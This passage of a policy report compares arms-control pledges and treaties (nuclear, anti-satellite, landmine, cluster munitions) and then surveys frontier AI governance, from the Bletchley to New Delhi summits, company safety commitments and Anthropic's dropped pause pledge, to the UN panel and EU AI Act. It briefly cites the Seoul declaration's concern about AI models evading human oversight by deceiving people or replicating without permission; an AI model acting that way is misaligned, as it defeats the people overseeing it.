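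Bush wanted to act quickly because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised doubts about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke apart, and thousands of them were outside Russia. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July, had taken nine years to negotiate. By May 1992 the Soviet tactical weapons in the other republics were back in Russia. According to declassified American figures, the total US nuclear stockpile fell from about 19,000 weapons in 1991 to about 13,700 in 1992, and the initiatives account for a large part of the drop.

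Neither side could inspect the other's work. They had no agreed count of the weapons at the start, so estimates of how many Russia destroyed differ by thousands. When an American official complained in 2004 that Russia had not finished, its foreign ministry replied that the measures had been a goodwill gesture and not an obligation. The United States has since begun developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines. Either government can reverse its 1991 decision without breaking a treaty.

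No treaty has limited tactical nuclear weapons. In 1991 the US and Soviet governments thought they had little use for most of them, but Russia came to value its remaining ones more as its conventional forces weakened. The pledge achieved a great deal while both sides wanted to disarm, but the chance to make it binding may have passed before anyone tried.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation began in November 2002 with 93 states, and more than 140 have now joined, including the United States, Russia and, since 2016, India. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have stayed out, so the code does not cover several of the missile programmes that worry other governments most.

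States that join promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. They also promise to notify each other before launching a missile or space rocket, and to submit an annual declaration about their policies. Austria collects the notices and passes them on.

The promise of restraint is so vague that a state could build a new generation of missiles and claim to be keeping it. The notices are more useful because they make a government less likely to mistake a test for an attack. But they depend on reciprocity, and in 2008 Russia stopped sending them for a time, complaining that the United States was not sending any. Both countries later took part. The code does not cover cruise missiles, and there has been little pressure to turn it into a treaty.

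### The anti-satellite test pledge

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Astronauts on the International Space Station had to take shelter. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth.

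That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile in this way, the United States has joined, but China, India and Russia have not.

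The pledge gave up little that the American armed forces needed. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite with a missile-defence interceptor, and under the pledge it can still test such weapons against an empty point in space. The pledge also does not ban the weapons themselves or their use in war. China and Russia objected to these gaps, and prefer a treaty they proposed in 2008 that would ban placing weapons in space. The United States has rejected their draft because it has no means of verification and would not cover ground-based anti-satellite missiles.

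Verification is not the obstacle to a treaty on the tests, because several countries track debris in orbit. The chance of detecting a violation is far above the level needed for restraint in the repeated game. No government destroyed a satellite this way in the three years after Harris's announcement, but earlier tests were often years apart, so the pause may have little to do with the pledge.

### Eight pledges compared

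The table puts these four pledges beside the four that became treaties, with autonomous weapons in the last row. "Military value" is how much the leading powers valued what the pledge restricted when they made it. The scores are rough judgements.

| Pledge | Military value | Ease of verification | Precision | Leadership by a major power | Time to a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | High | Hard underground, easier elsewhere | High | United States, Britain and Soviet Union | 4 years 9 months |
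| No weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1963 | Low | Moderate | High | United States and Soviet Union | 3 years 3 months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Hard | High | United States | 2 years 4 months |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Moderate | High | United States | 6 weeks |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Low | Hard | Moderate | United States and Soviet Union, then Russia | None after 35 years |
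| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | High | Easy for launches, hard for restraint | High for notices, low for restraint | Shared, with no clear leader | None after 24 years |
| Cyber norms, 2015 | High | Hard | Low | Divided over a treaty | None after 11 years |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Moderate | Easy | High | United States, with China and Russia opposed | None after 4 years |
| Autonomous weapons principles, 2019 | High | Hard | Low | None; United States and Russia resist a treaty | None after 7 years |

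Pledges became binding most readily when the weapon had little military value and a major power led on terms its main rivals could accept. The nuclear test moratorium is a partial exception because tests were valuable, but the treaty that followed did not ban the underground tests that both sides wanted to continue. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives fit this pattern less well, since they led to no treaty even though the weapons had lost much of their value and both powers took part.

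Ease of verification does not distinguish the pledges that became binding from those that stayed voluntary. States soon agreed to a treaty on biological weapons even though compliance was hard to verify, but no treaty bans anti-satellite tests, which are easy to detect. Precision is a somewhat better guide, since all four pledges that became binding named a fairly specific thing that states would not do, but the anti-satellite pledge does too.

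The principles on autonomous weapons most resemble the cyber norms. Both cover capabilities that armed forces value and conduct that is hard to check, and both leave a lot for each government to decide. But a treaty seems more likely for autonomous weapons. In cyberspace, Russia and China want a treaty that Western governments reject. With autonomous weapons, most parties to the CCW are ready to negotiate from an existing draft, and the main obstacle is resistance from the United States and Russia. If the test ban is any guide, those two would be more likely to accept a protocol that left out the uses they value most.

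The eight cases in the table cannot show that any of these factors causes a pledge to become binding. Four were chosen because they became treaties and four because they did not, so the even split does not indicate how often pledges become binding. A fair test would start from a full list of pledges, including forgotten ones, and score each on these factors before looking at the outcome. Military value is especially easy to misjudge in hindsight, because governments tend to describe a weapon as useless once they have decided to give it up. The support of rival powers is also almost part of the outcome, since a treaty among those powers requires it.

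A factor could also match the outcomes by chance. There are 70 ways to pick four cases out of eight, so an irrelevant factor present in four of them would have a 1 in 70 chance of matching exactly the four that hardened. Someone who tested twelve independent factors of this kind, the number of conditions Crootof lists for a successful weapons ban, would have about a one in six chance of finding at least one perfect match.

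The cases are also not independent. The United States took part in all eight, and the 1963 test ban made the agreement on weapons in orbit easier to reach. Some of the voluntary pledges may also become binding later. In early December 2026 the anti-satellite pledge was about four years and eight months old, slightly less than the time between the start of the nuclear test moratorium and the treaty that followed it.

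## Whether legal force changes what states do

Washington and Moscow both backed the four treaties that grew out of earlier pledges. Governments that negotiated a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would probably have the support of neither. States have twice made weapons treaties without that support, banning antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might be worth having if those bans changed what armies did, but it would add little if their members only promised what they would have done anyway.

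### Two treaties made outside the CCW

The CCW has had a protocol on mines since 1980. At the 1995–96 review conference, which also banned blinding lasers, many governments wanted to ban antipersonnel mines outright. Several military powers did not, and the consensus rule gave each of them a veto. In May 1996 the parties settled for stricter rules on the design and use of mines, and gave themselves up to nine years to meet some of them.

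That October, Canada hosted a meeting of governments that favoured a ban. At its close, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy surprised most delegates by inviting them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the draft, and states negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle a dispute. The United States took part and asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban took full effect. It could have held up the treaty in the CCW until it got them, but the other governments in Oslo refused, and the United States stayed out. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

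The CCW's parties could not even agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small explosives called submunitions. Their review conference met in November 2006, a few months after Israel had fired millions of submunitions into southern Lebanon. When the parties failed to agree on a negotiating mandate, Norway announced that it would host talks outside the CCW, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

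The Dublin text makes an exception relevant to autonomous weapons. It does not ban a weapon that carries fewer than ten submunitions if each one can detect and engage a single target, meets weight requirements, and has ways to disable itself. The negotiators thus accepted that a submunition that finds its own target may endanger civilians less than one that falls at random. The United States makes a similar argument for autonomy in general.

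The second forum also had a drawback. In 2011 the CCW's parties tried to agree on a weaker protocol that would have banned most cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States and several other large producers supported it. About 50 states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, refused because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had banned. They may have been right to refuse, but the states with the largest stockpiles ended up with no new limits. South Africa's warning about dividing the autonomous weapons talks between forums concerns much the same risk.

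### What the members did

The table gives the position of both treaties in late 2026, except that the landmine figures for stockpiles and producers date from late 2025.

| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munitions treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| Weapons destroyed by parties | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |
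| States that produce the weapon or have not ruled it out | 12, all outside the treaty | 18, all outside the treaty |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other leftover explosives | 1,063 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |

The destroyed stockpiles are the best evidence that the treaties changed what states do, since a government that had no plans to use mines could have left them in storage. Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counts 94 parties that have destroyed all their stocks. In December 2023, Peru destroyed the last cluster munitions that any member of the treaty banning them had declared, according to a UN news release carried by Publicnow (2024). Some of these weapons were old and would eventually have been scrapped, so the totals overstate the treaties' effect, but it is hard to say by how much.

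Members have also kept the ban on using cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since 2008. Someone used them in the north of Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but investigators could not establish who. Members have complied less consistently with the landmine ban. Greece and Ukraine missed their 2008 and 2010 deadlines for destroying stockpiled mines, and both still have some. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border in 2025, which Cambodia denied.

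Members of the cluster munitions treaty have been worse at reporting. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), only about half regularly file the required yearly report, and five have never filed their first. Reporting is far easier for a government than giving up a weapon. If members of a treaty on autonomous weapons were equally careless, their rivals would learn little from required reports on reviews and training, even though reporting duties are the easiest part of a treaty to check.

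Casualty figures are a poor measure of either treaty's effect. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013, and then rose. The 6,929 recorded in 2025 were the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. In 2024 the largest share of casualties came from improvised mines, which are mostly the work of armed groups. The totals seem to follow wars more closely than membership, so neither the earlier fall nor the later rise proves whether the treaty worked.

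Clearing old mines saves lives more directly. The landmine treaty gives each member ten years to clear its land, but most need longer. Of the 32 parties with a deadline still running in late 2025, 26 had been working on clearance for two decades or more. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, was one of the three biggest donors to this work in 2024. When it froze foreign aid in February 2025, clearance of cluster munitions stopped or slowed in several regions.

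### What non-members did

The treaties changed the behaviour of non-members mainly through trade. At least 15 countries once supplied more than 50 types of cluster munition to at least 60 others, according to Handicap International. Since the treaty banning these weapons entered into force, no member is known to have exported any except for purposes the treaty allows, such as training and destruction. With fewer buyers, some producers outside the treaty also stopped making them. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing the difficulty of getting political approval for sales abroad. Israel said in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped.

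This effect turned out to be reversible. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the Pentagon (Mines Action Canada, 2026). By then, the United States had announced at least seven transfers of its own stocks to Ukraine. In August 2026, the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 more from Türkiye through private companies in three countries, including Bulgaria, which has joined the treaty and must not assist in such transfers. If the delivery goes ahead through a Bulgarian company, it will test whether a member enforces the ban against a powerful ally.

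The Mine Ban Treaty may have influenced even the United States, which never joined it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for decades the country produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But some of this restraint would probably have happened without the treaty, since the US moratorium on exports dates from 1992, five years earlier.

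The Mine Ban Treaty gave American policy a standard to aim at. In 2014 the White House promised to look for ways to comply that would "ultimately allow us to accede", in a statement reproduced by DoD News (2014). The Obama and Biden administrations both adopted most of the treaty's rules everywhere except Korea. Adam Bower argues more generally in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change what the most powerful states regard as acceptable even if they refuse to join.

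American policy on land mines also shows that a state following a treaty without consenting to it can change course without owing other governments notice or an explanation. Donald Trump's first administration dropped Barack Obama's limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that ended them again. It lifted the geographic restriction, let regional commanders decide when to use mines, and limited the destruction of stocks to mines that are "inoperable or unsafe". The public learned of the memo 17 days later from a *Washington Post* story, which the Daily Herald ran as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

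The same month, the UN General Assembly held its annual vote on a resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Of the 138 states that voted in favour, 25 have not joined the treaty. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia. The stigma against cluster munitions therefore extends well beyond the treaty's members, but it has been weakest where the weapons cause the most casualties. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties recorded in 2025, and all 946 were in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which is a member.

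### The withdrawals

No state had left either treaty until Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect on 6 March 2025. Its parliament had approved leaving in July 2024, arguing that a small country next to Russia could not safely rule out a useful weapon. At least 47 countries condemned the move, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025).

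Later that month ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty as well, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022 and has laid mines there on a large scale. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the threat alone did not determine whether a state left.

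The withdrawals were lawful. The treaty required the five states to announce that they were leaving and wait six months, but it didn't keep them in. Other governments had time to object, and none of the five changed its mind.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal from the landmine treaty cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The other parties replied that December that the treaty does not allow suspension. According to ABC News, Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines. The restriction on withdrawal was meant for this situation, but it seems to have had little effect on a government fighting for its country's survival against an army that had never accepted the ban.

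The departures are also some of the best evidence that the treaty had required a real sacrifice. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, after long hesitation. Each destroyed about a million mines, Finland after joining and Poland mostly in the years before. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to start production, according to Abramson. Finland and Poland could have kept at least some of their old stocks if they had never joined. The treaty left them with fewer mines for more than a decade, and that effect will last until new production makes up the difference.

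By late 2026 the landmine treaty had lost about 3 per cent of its members and gained Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga. Other governments disagreed about how strongly to respond. In their December 2025 report, the parties expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Four of those five later proposed negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons within a year. A July 2026 working paper for the cluster munitions treaty's review conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) acknowledged "recent challenges to the norms", including the withdrawal and new transfers.

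### Why high compliance can mislead

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the classic reason to distrust records like these in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had concluded from states' high compliance with treaties that punishment matters little. Downs and his colleagues replied that states may comply because most treaties require little of them. They called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. A deeper treaty gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. The paper supports this argument with theory and examples from arms control, trade and the environment, but does not estimate how many treaties are shallow.

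The same logic applies to membership, because states tend to join treaties they already mean to keep. Researchers call this the selection problem. Suppose 100 states join a ban on a weapon and 50 stay out. Only 20 of the members have any military interest in the weapon, compared with 40 of the outsiders. Half of the interested states use it, whether or not they have joined. Then 10 per cent of members use the weapon, compared with 40 per cent of outsiders. The treaty appears to cut use by three quarters, although it has no effect in this example.

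The selection problem is serious for the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Many members had never made these weapons or planned to use them, so the treaties don't deserve credit for their good behaviour. The stockpiles that members gave up partly answer this objection. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, adds that giving up nuclear weapons by law has a disadvantage for every state, because no state can predict what it will need in the distant future. Finland's government would presumably make the same argument about giving up landmines.

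### What the statistical studies found

Researchers have studied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely than any other arms-control agreement. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection by estimating how inclined each state was to make such commitments, partly from its record with other treaties, and then comparing states with similar inclinations. Those that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

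Other studies have had different results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* draws on Fuhrmann and Lupu's own summary of 13 quantitative studies, whose results varied, and examines whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect. There is good reason to doubt it, because few states have ever tried to build a bomb, nearly every country has joined the treaty, and the few outside it are mostly those that wanted nuclear weapons.

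Even if the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty works, it is a poor guide to what would happen without the major powers, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of it and pressed their allies to join. It also comes with inspections. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. A treaty on autonomous weapons would start without major-power backing or inspections.

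In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, in fields from human rights to the environment, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties that worked seemed to do so early, more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slower legal processes. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could add that seemed likely to improve treaties in the other fields, including security.

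This is discouraging for a treaty without the major powers, but less decisive than it sounds. An average over many fields is weak evidence about a particular weapon ban, and humanitarian treaties may aim at things that are harder to change or measure than trade. How discouraging the result is also depends heavily on what counts as enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published plan for a review of this kind, included "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. Small states can name and shame without help from the United States or Russia. But the tactic seems to have limits, since 47 condemnations did not bring Lithuania back into the treaty it had left.

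Voluntary texts do not necessarily do better. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* studied a World Health Organization code meant to stop rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses. Four years after governments adopted it, most of the informed observers questioned in four rich countries said it had not directly caused any significant change in policy. The study did not compare the code with a treaty, so it cannot show that a binding version would have worked. But anyone who cites Hoffman's results against a treaty should also ask whether the pledge replacing it would change what states do.

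### What a treaty without the United States and Russia could do

A treaty on autonomous weapons could stop its members from buying or building weapons that no person can adequately control, and oblige them to write the limits into national law and military training. Its effect would depend on who joined. Most of the 70 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate in September 2026 do not make advanced weapons, so their membership alone would largely be the shallow commitment that Downs and his colleagues described. Britain, France and Germany would give up more, but none of them has promised to join a treaty that the United States rejects.

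It could also influence the arms trade, though less than the cluster munitions treaty did. A company can't sell cluster bombs to members in any form, but it could sell them the same drone it sells to everyone else with a function switched off. Members' banks and suppliers might still avoid firms that sell the unrestricted version, which could matter to companies that depend on European money or parts.

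Allies of the United States would need a rule for fighting alongside it. The cluster munitions treaty lets members take part in operations with states that use the banned weapon, as long as they do not use it or request its use. With software, it would be harder to tell whether a member was using the weapon. If the expert group's characterisation covers networks of sensors, a Belgian radar that fed data to an American system could be part of an autonomous weapon. Belgium, which wants a protocol quickly, would have to settle this before signing a similar treaty outside the CCW.

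Such a treaty could not keep autonomous weapons out of a war between non-members. It would probably also do little in a war like Ukraine's, where a member would face an enemy that used them freely. States near Russia would have strong reasons not to join the treaty, or to leave it once the weapons proved useful.

Its effects would also be easier to undo. Finland and Poland cannot recover the mines they destroyed, and rebuilding their stocks takes money and time. A member that had given up autonomous attack could restore it with a software update, perhaps overnight, if it had kept the code. The most durable achievement of the earlier bans, the destruction of weapons, therefore has no close equivalent here unless negotiators also limit hardware.

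A treaty on autonomous weapons could influence American policy, but that would take luck. Support for the landmine treaty drew on photographs and testimony of people who had lost limbs, and many American officers thought they could do without landmines. Autonomous weapons have not yet produced a comparable group of victims, and the Pentagon wants these weapons. A future administration might adopt the treaty's standard as its own policy, as two did with landmines, but the next one could drop it by memo.

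Negotiators would have to decide how hard it should be to leave the treaty. If they copied the landmine treaty's clause, a member could not withdraw during a war, when it would be most tempted to. Ukraine's example suggests that a country at war may not obey such a clause, and governments that expect a war might refuse to join because of it. A longer notice period in peacetime would be easier to accept and would give a member's rivals more warning. But because software changes so quickly, the member could spend those months preparing to use its weapons autonomously as soon as the treaty stopped binding it.

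## What governments and companies have promised on frontier AI

Since 2023, governments have also held four summits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. None produced a binding instrument, much like the result in Geneva. But private companies build these models, and some of their promises were stricter than anything governments accepted.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

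Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they resolved only to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and to build "respective risk-based policies" that could differ from country to country. The declaration did not require any government to test a model or stop anyone from releasing one.

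The next day, ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies agreed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) that governments and developers should work together on testing. China was not part of this smaller group.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most precise of the state texts, a ministerial statement from 27 countries and the EU that is reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers said that models could pose severe risks by giving meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France.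 This was a weak promise, but it had a definite subject and a date. China joined the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but it was not among the countries behind the statement.

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds and does not mention the proposals. It covers only civil uses of AI, and its priorities include access to the technology, jobs, energy and market concentration. On safety, the participants praised the first two summits and wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" (Digital Watch, *AI Action Summit*, 2025).

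The United States and Britain refused to sign even this statement. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Another statement at the summit called for human oversight in warfare and restrictions on fully autonomous military systems. Only 26 of 60 countries agreed to it, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*.

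Both governments returned in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including China and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the word "risk". Governments had affirmed at Bletchley that a deeper understanding of the risks was "especially urgent", but in New Delhi they noted that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

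| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | Most specific undertaking on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Cooperate to identify and understand them, and act "as appropriate" |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Identify thresholds, aiming for proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | Yes | None |
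| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | None |

States' promises on severe risk became more precise once, in Seoul, and then disappeared from the main texts. The agreement with the broadest support has the least to do with frontier risk. But weak wording did not guarantee support. The United States rejected the Paris statement over its content and later declined to endorse the 2026 document on military AI.

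Opponents of regulation may not have caused the whole shift. Each host set its own agenda, and many of the countries that joined later had other priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government with little computing power and no frontier developer has an obvious reason to care more about access to AI than about thresholds for models it does not build.

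### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made their own promises at the Seoul summit, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to:

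- assess the risks of its models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so.

The last item goes well beyond the summit declarations, because governments never promised to stop a model under any conditions. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and no outside body decides whether it has crossed one. This resembles Russia's position on weapons, under which every state accepts human control and decides for itself what that requires.

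The companies also kept the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the changes publicly. This is sensible while the science is young, but it also lets a company loosen its framework and still argue that it is following the commitments.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Publication is the easiest promise to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, out of the twenty that have joined the commitments. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen companies, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, were among the four that joined later. The six original companies not on the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai. METR compiled this version of the list before Anthropic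 revised its policy in February 2026, so some of the eight unlisted companies may have published since.

Having a policy does not require much of a company. If the policy defines a threshold with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurement, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. If the company later rewrites the policy without listing the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or weakened its commitment.

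Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, less than six months after the summit, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Cooperation later grew in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing AI models, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Testing before release is the best example in this section of a vague pledge that led to more definite arrangements, though still without a legal duty.

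### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised more than most companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause the training or delay the release of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

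The Dutch defence minister described the same prisoner's dilemma for armies that month. The argument for dropping the pledge is stronger for a company whose competitors are close behind than for one with a long lead, and it supports common rules at least as well.

Critics were not persuaded, and in November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cite the February decision. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They do not all want the same alternative, since some favour faster AI development.

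Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment is debatable. A company that no longer promises to stop by itself is hardly keeping an unqualified promise not to develop a model above its risk thresholds. But the Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches if they give reasons, as Anthropic did, and nobody has the authority to settle the question. The change came before any public test of the promise, so it is weak evidence about what Anthropic would have done with a model it considered too dangerous. It is stronger evidence that competition can weaken a voluntary limit before a company has to apply it.

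### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without a vote. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) requires the panel of 40 experts to write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days.

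Neither body may deal with military AI. Negotiators made this limit explicit in a June 2025 draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Software that recommends targets to an officer therefore falls outside the panel's work. It probably also falls outside the Geneva talks, because it does not attack targets itself. The voluntary texts on military AI, such as those of the REAIM summits, cover this software.

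The United States had let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel cannot recommend or impose policy, so Washington's objection went well beyond binding law.

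The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also said that governments that wait for clear evidence before making rules may miss the chance to act. But the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

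The first dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs' summary records where views were converging, but governments did not negotiate it and it creates no commitments.

The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is slightly more ambitious. Its co-chairs are to hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. Even if the talks succeed, the result will only contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement from 2024.

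### Binding rules in Europe

Binding international law on AI exists, at least on paper. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and assess and manage the risks. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day.

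Signing the convention did not bind the signatories. It enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The United States looks very unlikely to ratify it under the current administration.

The convention also leaves its parties considerable freedom. They do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and national defence is outside its scope. For private companies, a party can apply the convention's own obligations or take other suitable measures. The convention creates legal obligations, but with little precision or delegation. This helps explain how the United States could sign a treaty on AI while refusing one on autonomous weapons.

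The EU's AI Act is much more demanding. It applies directly to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, including American and Chinese companies. They must all document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

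The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. That threshold is far more precise than any trigger produced at a summit, but it could quickly become outdated. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that it covered a handful of models when the Act passed and might cover hundreds within a few years. The European Commission can change the threshold.

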